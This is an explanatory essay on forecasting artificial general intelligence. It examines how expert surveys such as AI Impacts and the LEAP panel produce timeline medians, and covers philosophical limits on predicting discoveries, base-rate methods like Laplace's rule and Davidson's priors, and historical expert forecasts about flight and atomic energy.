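# Unforeseen Technological Breakthroughs and the Limits of Expert Timelines

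## What does an expert timeline say, and what would it take to bound a breakthrough?

An expert timeline is a forecast, pooled from many specialists, of when a technology will exist. It is usually reported to the public as a median year, the year by which the pooled forecast gives the technology a 50% chance of existing. Most recent arguments about these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Surveys of specialists have tended to place AGI decades away, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, gained some abilities sooner than many people in the field had expected. Some observers now think a timeline of several decades is worthless because the next breakthrough (an advance that makes a capability feasible much sooner than the prevailing forecast implied) could come at any moment. Others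 still plan as if nothing could happen before the median year. To judge between these views, we need to know what the surveyors asked, what the experts answered, and how the analysts turned thousands of answers into a single year.

### How answers become a date

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of these surveys. Its respondents are researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

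In the 2023 survey round described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. Half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years until each. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated a probability for each. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters) to each person's three points, which gave every respondent an implied probability for every year, and averaged those probabilities across respondents year by year. The headline "median" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may not match the answer of the middle respondent or of anyone else.

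A small invented case shows what the pooling does. Three respondents' curves, read off at four dates, give these chances that the technology exists:

| By | A | B | C | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| 2045 | 90% | 35% | 5% | 43% | 35% |
| 2055 | 98% | 60% | 10% | 56% | 60% |
| 2075 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% at about 2050 whether the analyst averages the three forecasts or takes the middle one. The two rules differ more at earlier and later dates. In 2035 the average is more than twice the middle value because A's high estimate raises it, and in 2075 C's low estimate pulls the average below the middle value. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and likewise found that the choice of rule hardly moved the 50% year but changed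 the rest of the curve a good deal.

That stability is a respectable reason for quoting the median. Another is that the obvious alternative, the mean number of years, is distorted by a few enormous answers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was more than 450,000 years, while the median answer was 50. Still, Adamczewski advises against printing the 50% year alone, because it hides how wide the pooled curve is and how far the experts disagree. The published 2023 curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. When he pooled the HLMI answers with those to a sister question about occupations, the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for arrival by 2048.

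### Three readings of "experts say 2050"

A reader can take a forecast of 2050 to mean the most likely date for a breakthrough, the date by which it has even odds of happening, or the earliest date it could happen. These dates can be decades apart in the same forecast.

Suppose researchers solve 3% of the long-open problems on some list each year. That is the base rate, the past frequency of such events. A forecaster who knows nothing else about one problem on the list can use it as the problem's hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 3%, the chance that the solution comes in the first year is 3%. The chance that it comes in the second year is 0.97 × 3%, or 2.91%, because the problem must first go unsolved for a year, and the chance is slightly lower for each later year. The total chance of a solution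 within *n* years is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes one half in year 23.

If 2027 is the first year, the median date for a solution is 2049, but the most likely single year is 2027, which is also the earliest. A planner who read 2049 as the earliest possible date would overlook a 26% chance of a solution in the first ten years.

Only the earliest-date reading of a timeline is a bound, meaning a date before which arrival is impossible (a hard bound) or improbable to some stated degree (a soft bound). The survey respondents never assert a hard bound, and the probabilities they give for early dates count against one. In the 2023 round, the pooled curve that gave the much-quoted date of 2047 also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, about four years after the survey.

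### The 2026 panel forecast, worked through

The year 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), set out to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute also puts the questions to superforecasters, generalists it values for their strong record on short-range questions rather than for knowledge of AI. The same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the panel's answers is less likely to result from a change in who replied.

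The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

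So 2050 is an even-odds date only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. To drop the assumption, multiply by 0.8:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | With no such condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance of arrival reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the table's entries for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median near 2057. This correction makes the experts' forecast look more cautious than the headline figure, but the same table gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039.

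Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50% and, in the same order, the chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century at 10%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 9.5%, 72% and 25%, and the median of those is 25%. We would need the individual answers to know how large the error is in LEAP's case.

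These figures also imply a hazard rate, which is the chance that the breakthrough arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. The rate is roughly 1.7% a year from the survey date to 2039, about 2.6% from 2039 to 2050, and about 2.7% from 2050 to 2065. The panel's implied risk of arrival is therefore nearly the same in the decade before the median year, 2050, as in the decade after it.

The panelists were forecasting each other's judgment, since the question was whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. This lets the institute resolve a question that no instrument can settle, but a panelist might expect AGI in 2045 and expect colleagues to concede it in 2050. The institute has already had trouble reporting questions of this type. After critics objected, it reworded a result in its founding report that had looked like a plain probability of "rapid" progress. According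 to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected text reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario, which is a predicted share of votes rather than the probability of that scenario.

### Wording and who answers

Small changes in a question can move the answer by more than most disagreements about AI. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the year in which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, as Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 56 years apart.

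Grace and colleagues, who found the same gap in earlier rounds, say they do not know the cause, but they point to differences in how the questions are set up. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may bring obstacles to mind. In a 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that some people may read the occupations question as one about adoption, although its text rules that out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, where they describe the occupations date as requiring economic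 deployment.

The public hears mostly about the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and one gave both.

The form of the question affects the forecast even when the target is the same. In the 2023 round, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms at random, so a difference in expertise cannot explain the gap. Grace and colleagues weight both forms equally because they have no evidence about which is more accurate.

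Comparing surveys with each other is even harder. HLMI is more demanding than LEAP's AGI in two respects, since it includes physical work and must do the work more cheaply than people, yet its median forecast is earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in a poll of 103 researchers by the trade publication Cybernews, 22.3% said AGI already exists. The poll asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but the result shows that expert opinion on AGI means little unless the term is defined.

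The results also depend on who replies. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% responded, compared with 15% in 2023, and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed people invited by mistake. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team pays respondents, sends reminders, and words the invitation vaguely so that strong opinions about AI do not decide who takes part. Some skew remains. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner.

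The more serious gap is that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because they publish less and less at the six venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development and produce explosive growth. The sample is small and the question differs from the date of HLMI, but the finding suggests that a survey with more company researchers would have produced an earlier median. It is less clear that this median would be more accurate, since those researchers know more about unreleased systems but also gain if people believe in rapid progress.

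### What a bound would need

To rule out a breakthrough before a given date, one must show that no route to it is short enough. This is possible when a process has a known minimum length. For example, a ten-year drug trial that starts today cannot finish in three years. A long timeline based on a list of unsolved obstacles is weaker, because it shows that the known routes are long but doesn't rule out someone finding a shorter one.

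A soft bound requires less. Someone chooses a tolerable risk of early arrival, then finds the date before which the forecast stays under it. With a tolerance of 5%, the LEAP experts' forecast offers little protection. Their published figures start at 2039, by which time the chance is already about 20%. At a constant hazard of 1.7% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 5% in roughly three years. If the experts think the hazard is lower now and will rise, the date is later, but we can't tell how much later from the published quartiles.

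The early end of a pooled curve is also its least dependable part. Adamczewski gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the first expert says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of the odds, an equally respectable pooling rule, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. With the lower estimate, someone who wants to know whether the risk is under 2% will get opposite answers from the two rules.

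How far a small probability can be trusted depends on the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of many events, about one in twenty will happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Short-range questions help a little. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A single question can't establish whether the experts are well calibrated, especially about events decades away.

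Readers also can't settle the matter by deferring to the forecasters with the best records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. On LEAP's AGI question, however, superforecasters were the slightly more optimistic group.

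What a forecaster can do without a settled record is revise in a disciplined way as evidence comes in. The tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that AGI will arrive by 2039, at LEAP's 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a laboratory announces that its system has carried out a month-long research project unaided. A forecaster judges that there was a 60% chance of seeing such an announcement by now if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. If the laboratory would probably make the announcement either way, with chances of 60% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.2 and the same announcement raises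 the forecast from 20% to 23%. Similarly, if fifty experts agree but have all read the same papers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than fifty separate pieces of evidence would be.

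## Can a discovery be predicted before anyone knows how to make it?

The experts in these surveys estimate the probability that someone will build a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. A well-known philosophical argument holds that they cannot know this, because anyone who could foresee a discovery would already have made it. If the argument is right, pooling thousands of researchers' answers doesn't help, because none of them has the information.

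### Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its standard form in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, by which he meant the view that scholars can work out the future course of history from laws of historical development. Popper thought the book itself had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed to refute it "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. The refutation has five steps:

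1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that forecasts history as physics forecasts eclipses.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore a mistake.

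The argument depends mostly on its second step. If a scientist could state in full today a result that she will reach only next year, she would already have it, and it would not be next year's result. Popper held that the same is true of a calculating machine, and of a society of scientists trying to predict what they will jointly know.

Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, counts some simulations as predictions. In the model neighbourhoods Lohse discusses, residents with a mild preference about their neighbours end up in segregated blocks. No formula gives the final pattern directly, but a computer can run through the moves faster than real people could make them. But simulating researchers in enough detail to reach their result would be making the discovery early rather than predicting it, because whoever ran the simulation would then have the result.

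In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre names "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs, as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* recounts. He illustrates it with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

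In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity, and prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. He counts any forecast of events that depend heavily on knowledge people have yet to create as prophecy, even if it gives only probabilities instead of definite dates. He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so no probability they wrote down could have taken them into account.

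### Content and capability

MacIntyre's story works because the forecaster identifies the invention by its design. If he had instead predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that now takes four, his listener could have understood him, and the two could have bet on it without inventing anything. A sledge, a set of log rollers or a tame ox might each have made the prediction come true.

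The survey questions about AI are of this second sort. High-level machine intelligence and the LEAP panel's version of AGI are both defined by what a machine must be able to do and at what cost, without specifying how it works. Popper's proof that nobody can state the content of a future discovery does not rule out giving a sensible probability that some discovery will deliver a stated capability by a stated date. Popper allowed that economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions. Lohse likewise takes a prediction in social science to be a rough forecast that holds with a certain probability, and says that no philosopher in the field expects to foresee exactly what an organisation will do on a given day.

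Deutsch's examples are harder to answer, but not impossible. In 1900 a naval engineer who knew nothing of nuclear fission could still have asked when a ship would sail for a year without refuelling. He could not have known that uranium offered a route, so any probability he gave would have left out the most important fact and might have been badly wrong. Checking many forecasts against what happened would show whether forecasters can give useful probabilities despite such gaps.

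### Trends that outlast their causes

The most familiar evidence is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Engineers stayed close to that pace for decades while replacing much of what was inside the chip, including aluminium wiring with copper and flat transistors with upright fins. Someone who extended the trend in 1975 would have been roughly right about the transistor counts of 2010 without knowing about either change.

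Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far this kind of regularity extends. They assembled cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, acrylic fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured against the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

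(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. The factor in front accounts for error in the estimated size of the shocks. With data on five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 at one year ahead and 60 at ten years, so the typical error grows from about 1.5 times an ordinary year's shock to nearly 8 times.

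Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts from past years, each up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at the time. The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts. They could match the larger errors by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. Beyond about 11 years, real progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests, but they are still much more of a track record than anyone has for forecasts of AGI.

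A watt of solar panel capacity cost $256 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated this trend and put the chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price at about 5%. Their parameters imply a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents, with a very wide 95% interval, from roughly 2 cents to a little over a dollar. The forecast doesn't describe how anyone will make the panels. But it gives probabilities for an outcome that depends on future knowledge, which Deutsch thinks nobody can do, and we can inspect the method's past errors. Deutsch could fairly reply that the method doesn't explain why the trend should continue.

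In a related argument about trends, reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Popper says that watching one unique process doesn't help us foresee its future, just as watching a single caterpillar won't tell us that it will turn into a butterfly. Farmer and Lafond address this problem by studying 53 technologies together, so the size of the error bars on their solar power forecast depends partly on data on polystyrene and hard disks.

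Knowing more about the cause of a trend improves forecasts less than one might expect. Wright's law predicts a product's cost from the total number of units produced so far, rather than from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law performed only slightly better than a law based on time. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

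The regularity has limits. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no significant fall. Nuclear and solar power are about the same age, but the cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled while solar became vastly cheaper. Their results therefore apply only to technologies already known to be improving, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will be one of them. Rapid improvement also tends to be erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other in the data, but its typical random shock in a year was about as large as its average yearly fall.

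A trend can also end for one measure and continue for another. Processor clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s, when chips became too hot, while transistor counts kept climbing. A trend in cost or performance gives a date for a new capability only if someone knows what level is enough. Scaling laws for language models relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power, but they don't show how low the error must be for a new capability. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, there may be no relevant trend to extend.

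### Counting the failures

A forecaster with no trend to extrapolate and no known route to a discovery can still count the years people have tried and failed to make it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in any one year. Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives

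∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same step, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more failures follow once *n* have happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So the chance of success within the next *m* years is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting every year from 1956 to 2025 as a failure to build human-level AI gives n = 70. The chance of success in the next year is then 1 − 71/72, or about 1.4%, and the chance within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years.

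This hazard falls as failures accumulate, because each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. After ten more failed years it would be 1.2%, whereas the hazard in the earlier example of long-open problems stayed at 3%. It falls fast enough that the average waiting time is infinite, although the median is 71 years.

The rule starts out too optimistic. Applied at the beginning of 1956, it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving that year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, or 99% if it counted in months rather than years. After 70 years without success, the choice of unit hardly matters, since months give 12.5% for the next decade and years give 12.3%. The initial optimism still matters, because the doubt in the 12% estimate comes almost entirely from those past failures and hardly at all from the ordinary knowledge that ambitious research projects take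 a long time.

### Davidson's priors

Davidson (2021) fixes this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and is told only two things each year: how much effort has gone into AI, and that AGI has not yet arrived. He then asks what that person should believe.

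His main change is to replace Laplace's 50% for the first year with a lower number, which he calls the first-trial probability. If that number is 1/N, and the other settings stay as Laplace had them, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule back. With 70 failures the results are:

| First-trial probability | Next year | Next ten years |
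|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If the starting probability is low, the failures don't change it much. Someone who began at 1/300 is at 1/370 after 70 failures, because they never expected success so soon. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast for the coming decades has to come mainly from believing at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the fact that nobody has built it yet is not enough.

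So the estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson chooses by looking at other hard projects. He lists 11 major advances by serious scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years. They suggest a probability between 1/300 and 1/50, depending on how much one corrects for having picked successes. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a probability below 1/130. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

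There is also the question of what counts as a try. A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should presumably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions. One counts a trial whenever the total number of researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1%, and the other whenever the computing power used to develop the largest AI system grows by 1%. His results for AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, are:

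| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson sets up the numbers so that switching to researcher-years would have changed nothing if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the typical rate for American research as a whole. But the source he prefers suggests growth of about 11%, so each calendar year contains more trials than a year in an ordinary field.

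Computing power grew faster still. On Davidson's assumptions, the computing power used for the largest system rose by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, and would rise by another 3.3 to 6.3 by 2036. Each power of ten counts as about 230 trials, so in the faster case the 16 years from 2020 would hold more than a third as many trials as the previous 64. Davidson also gives some weight to the idea that nobody had a real chance of building AGI until computers approached the power of a brain, and this later starting date raises the figure.

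The forecast now depends on training budgets. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Rapid growth in spending means more trials per year, and so more chances of success, while it lasts. But past trials count as failures, and if growth slows, new trials will come more slowly too.

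Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It starts with equal weight on the three definitions and 10% on the possibility that AGI will never be built. Other inputs he finds plausible give probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036.

One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, objects that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to attach a probability to, and calls the method useless. Davidson argues that nobody has to believe in the trials, which are a way of spreading one's uncertainty over how much effort AGI will take. He gets similar answers, within a factor of two after the first few decades, from a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order.

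Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points out that the same prior should then apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a halt to ageing. This is a useful check, because a method that predicted several such breakthroughs each decade would quickly be proved wrong. Davidson does a rough version of the check himself. He supposes that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade, which is a reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/100.

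### What the count leaves out

Davidson's framework deliberately excludes evidence about how close researchers are to success or how fast they are progressing. Suppose two fields have each failed for 70 years, but one has nothing to show and the other has a prototype that performs most of the task. Laplace's rule gives both a 12% chance of success in the next decade. The rule also gives impossible projects a chance of success. After 800 years of failed perpetual-motion machines, it would put the chance of a working one in the next ten years at 1.2%, although the laws of thermodynamics rule it out.

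In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. It can also make the figures too low once systems improve, because a year in which AI advances greatly without reaching AGI still counts as another failure.

The LEAP experts, who do use evidence from watching the field, imply that AGI has about a 1.7% chance of arriving in each year up to 2039, if it has not arrived already. That is roughly six times the 0.3% that Davidson gets from his central first-trial probability when he treats each calendar year as a trial, and closer to twice what he gets when he counts computing power instead. The comparison is loose because the definitions of AGI differ, but most of the gap presumably reflects what the experts think they have learned from that evidence.

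## How often have experts been wrong about new technology, and in which direction?

The better specialists have forecast technology in the past, the more we can trust what AI specialists think they have learned from watching their field. Critics of expert forecasts usually cite a few stories from the early days of flight and nuclear energy, in which leading figures dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived.

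In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the writer and AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives several examples of experts who underestimated new technology. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Ernest Rutherford called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine" in 1933. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

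Yudkowsky argues that someone who can't see how to do a thing feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. If so, experts are about as likely to say "decades away" in either case, and the likelihood ratio of that forecast is close to 1. He doesn't claim that a technology always arrives soon after an expert says "fifty years". But his claim about the value of expert timelines is still strong, and the stories support it less well than their fame suggests.

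### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, discussed the prospects for atomic energy in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933, but the surviving reports don't settle how far into the future he meant to look. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The Times's report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), lacks that phrase but has him discussing the poor return from bombarding atoms with protons. The editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote a much less cautious version from a biography, in which Rutherford says we are not likely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

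Rutherford can't have been talking about fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938. The news in 1933 was an experiment from his own laboratory, in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released, so he was right about that method.

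According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?* (2011) that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release atomic energy, and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and in about 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

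But Badash and colleagues also describe a January 1936 lecture in which Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He probably wouldn't have told an audience this if he were trying to hide that route. He had also doubted that anyone could harness the atom in a 1923 newspaper interview, *The Power of the Atom*, nine years before the neutron was discovered. The simpler reading is that he thought the known methods hopeless and, at least by 1936, accepted that someone might find a new one.

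Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. While crossing Southampton Row, he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 but couldn't interest other physicists in the idea. In the last days of 1938, after indium, a later candidate, had also failed, he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He reversed the request a month later, after hearing about fission.

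Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he looked for it in the wrong elements. He gave up in December 1938, the same month that two chemists who weren't looking for a chain reaction discovered nuclear fission. A survey of physicists that month might have counted him among the pessimists.

Scientists also had no settled consensus on atomic energy before the discovery. After Rutherford's speech, the Associated Press found three American scientists who agreed with him, one who didn't believe the discovery of new principles had ended, and one, Ernest Lawrence, who wasn't sure of success but meant to keep trying. Badash and colleagues found the same range of opinion across four decades. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought atomic energy was inevitable, and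 might come soon or in a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it after the first trip to the moon. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, said in 1936 that practical use seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

Fermi's doubts were narrower and briefer than the anecdote implies. Around 1 February 1939, Szilard urged him to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange as part of the current debate about AI. By March, experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi had begun to reconsider. Byers (2002) recounts in *Fermi and Szilard* that Fermi then spent 1939 and 1940 working with Szilard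 to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible.

A single event can't refute a 10% forecast like Fermi's. If an overconfident forecaster's "10%" events happen 30% of the time, Fermi's case favours overconfidence over good calibration by a likelihood ratio of 3, which is some evidence but far from proof. In April 1939, Bohr said a bomb was out of the question because making one would take a whole country's efforts. The United States later had more than 100,000 people working on the task at once, so Bohr was roughly right about the scale of the work but wrong that nobody would attempt it.

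### Wilbur Wright and Simon Newcomb

The story that Wilbur Wright once said flight was fifty years away comes from Wright himself, in a speech to French aviators in November 1908, when he was already famous. He told it as a joke about his failings as a prophet. He had made the remark out of discouragement, not as a considered forecast, just after a bad season in which the brothers' glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

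Even so, this is the best of the stories for Yudkowsky's purpose. Wright knew as much about flying machines as anyone alive, and he changed his mind because a few months of wind-tunnel tests gave the brothers better figures for the lift of a wing. He couldn't have known in August 1901 how much difference those measurements would make.

Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known astronomers, published his doubts about flying machines in a September 1901 magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?* He wrote that the answer depended first on whether people would make the necessary scientific discoveries. He also predicted, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009), that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

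His reason was a law of scale, which he set out in another article in October 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary, explains that enlarging a machine without changing its design increases its weight with the cube of its length, but its wing area only with the square. If a builder doubles every dimension, the machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must hold up twice the weight.

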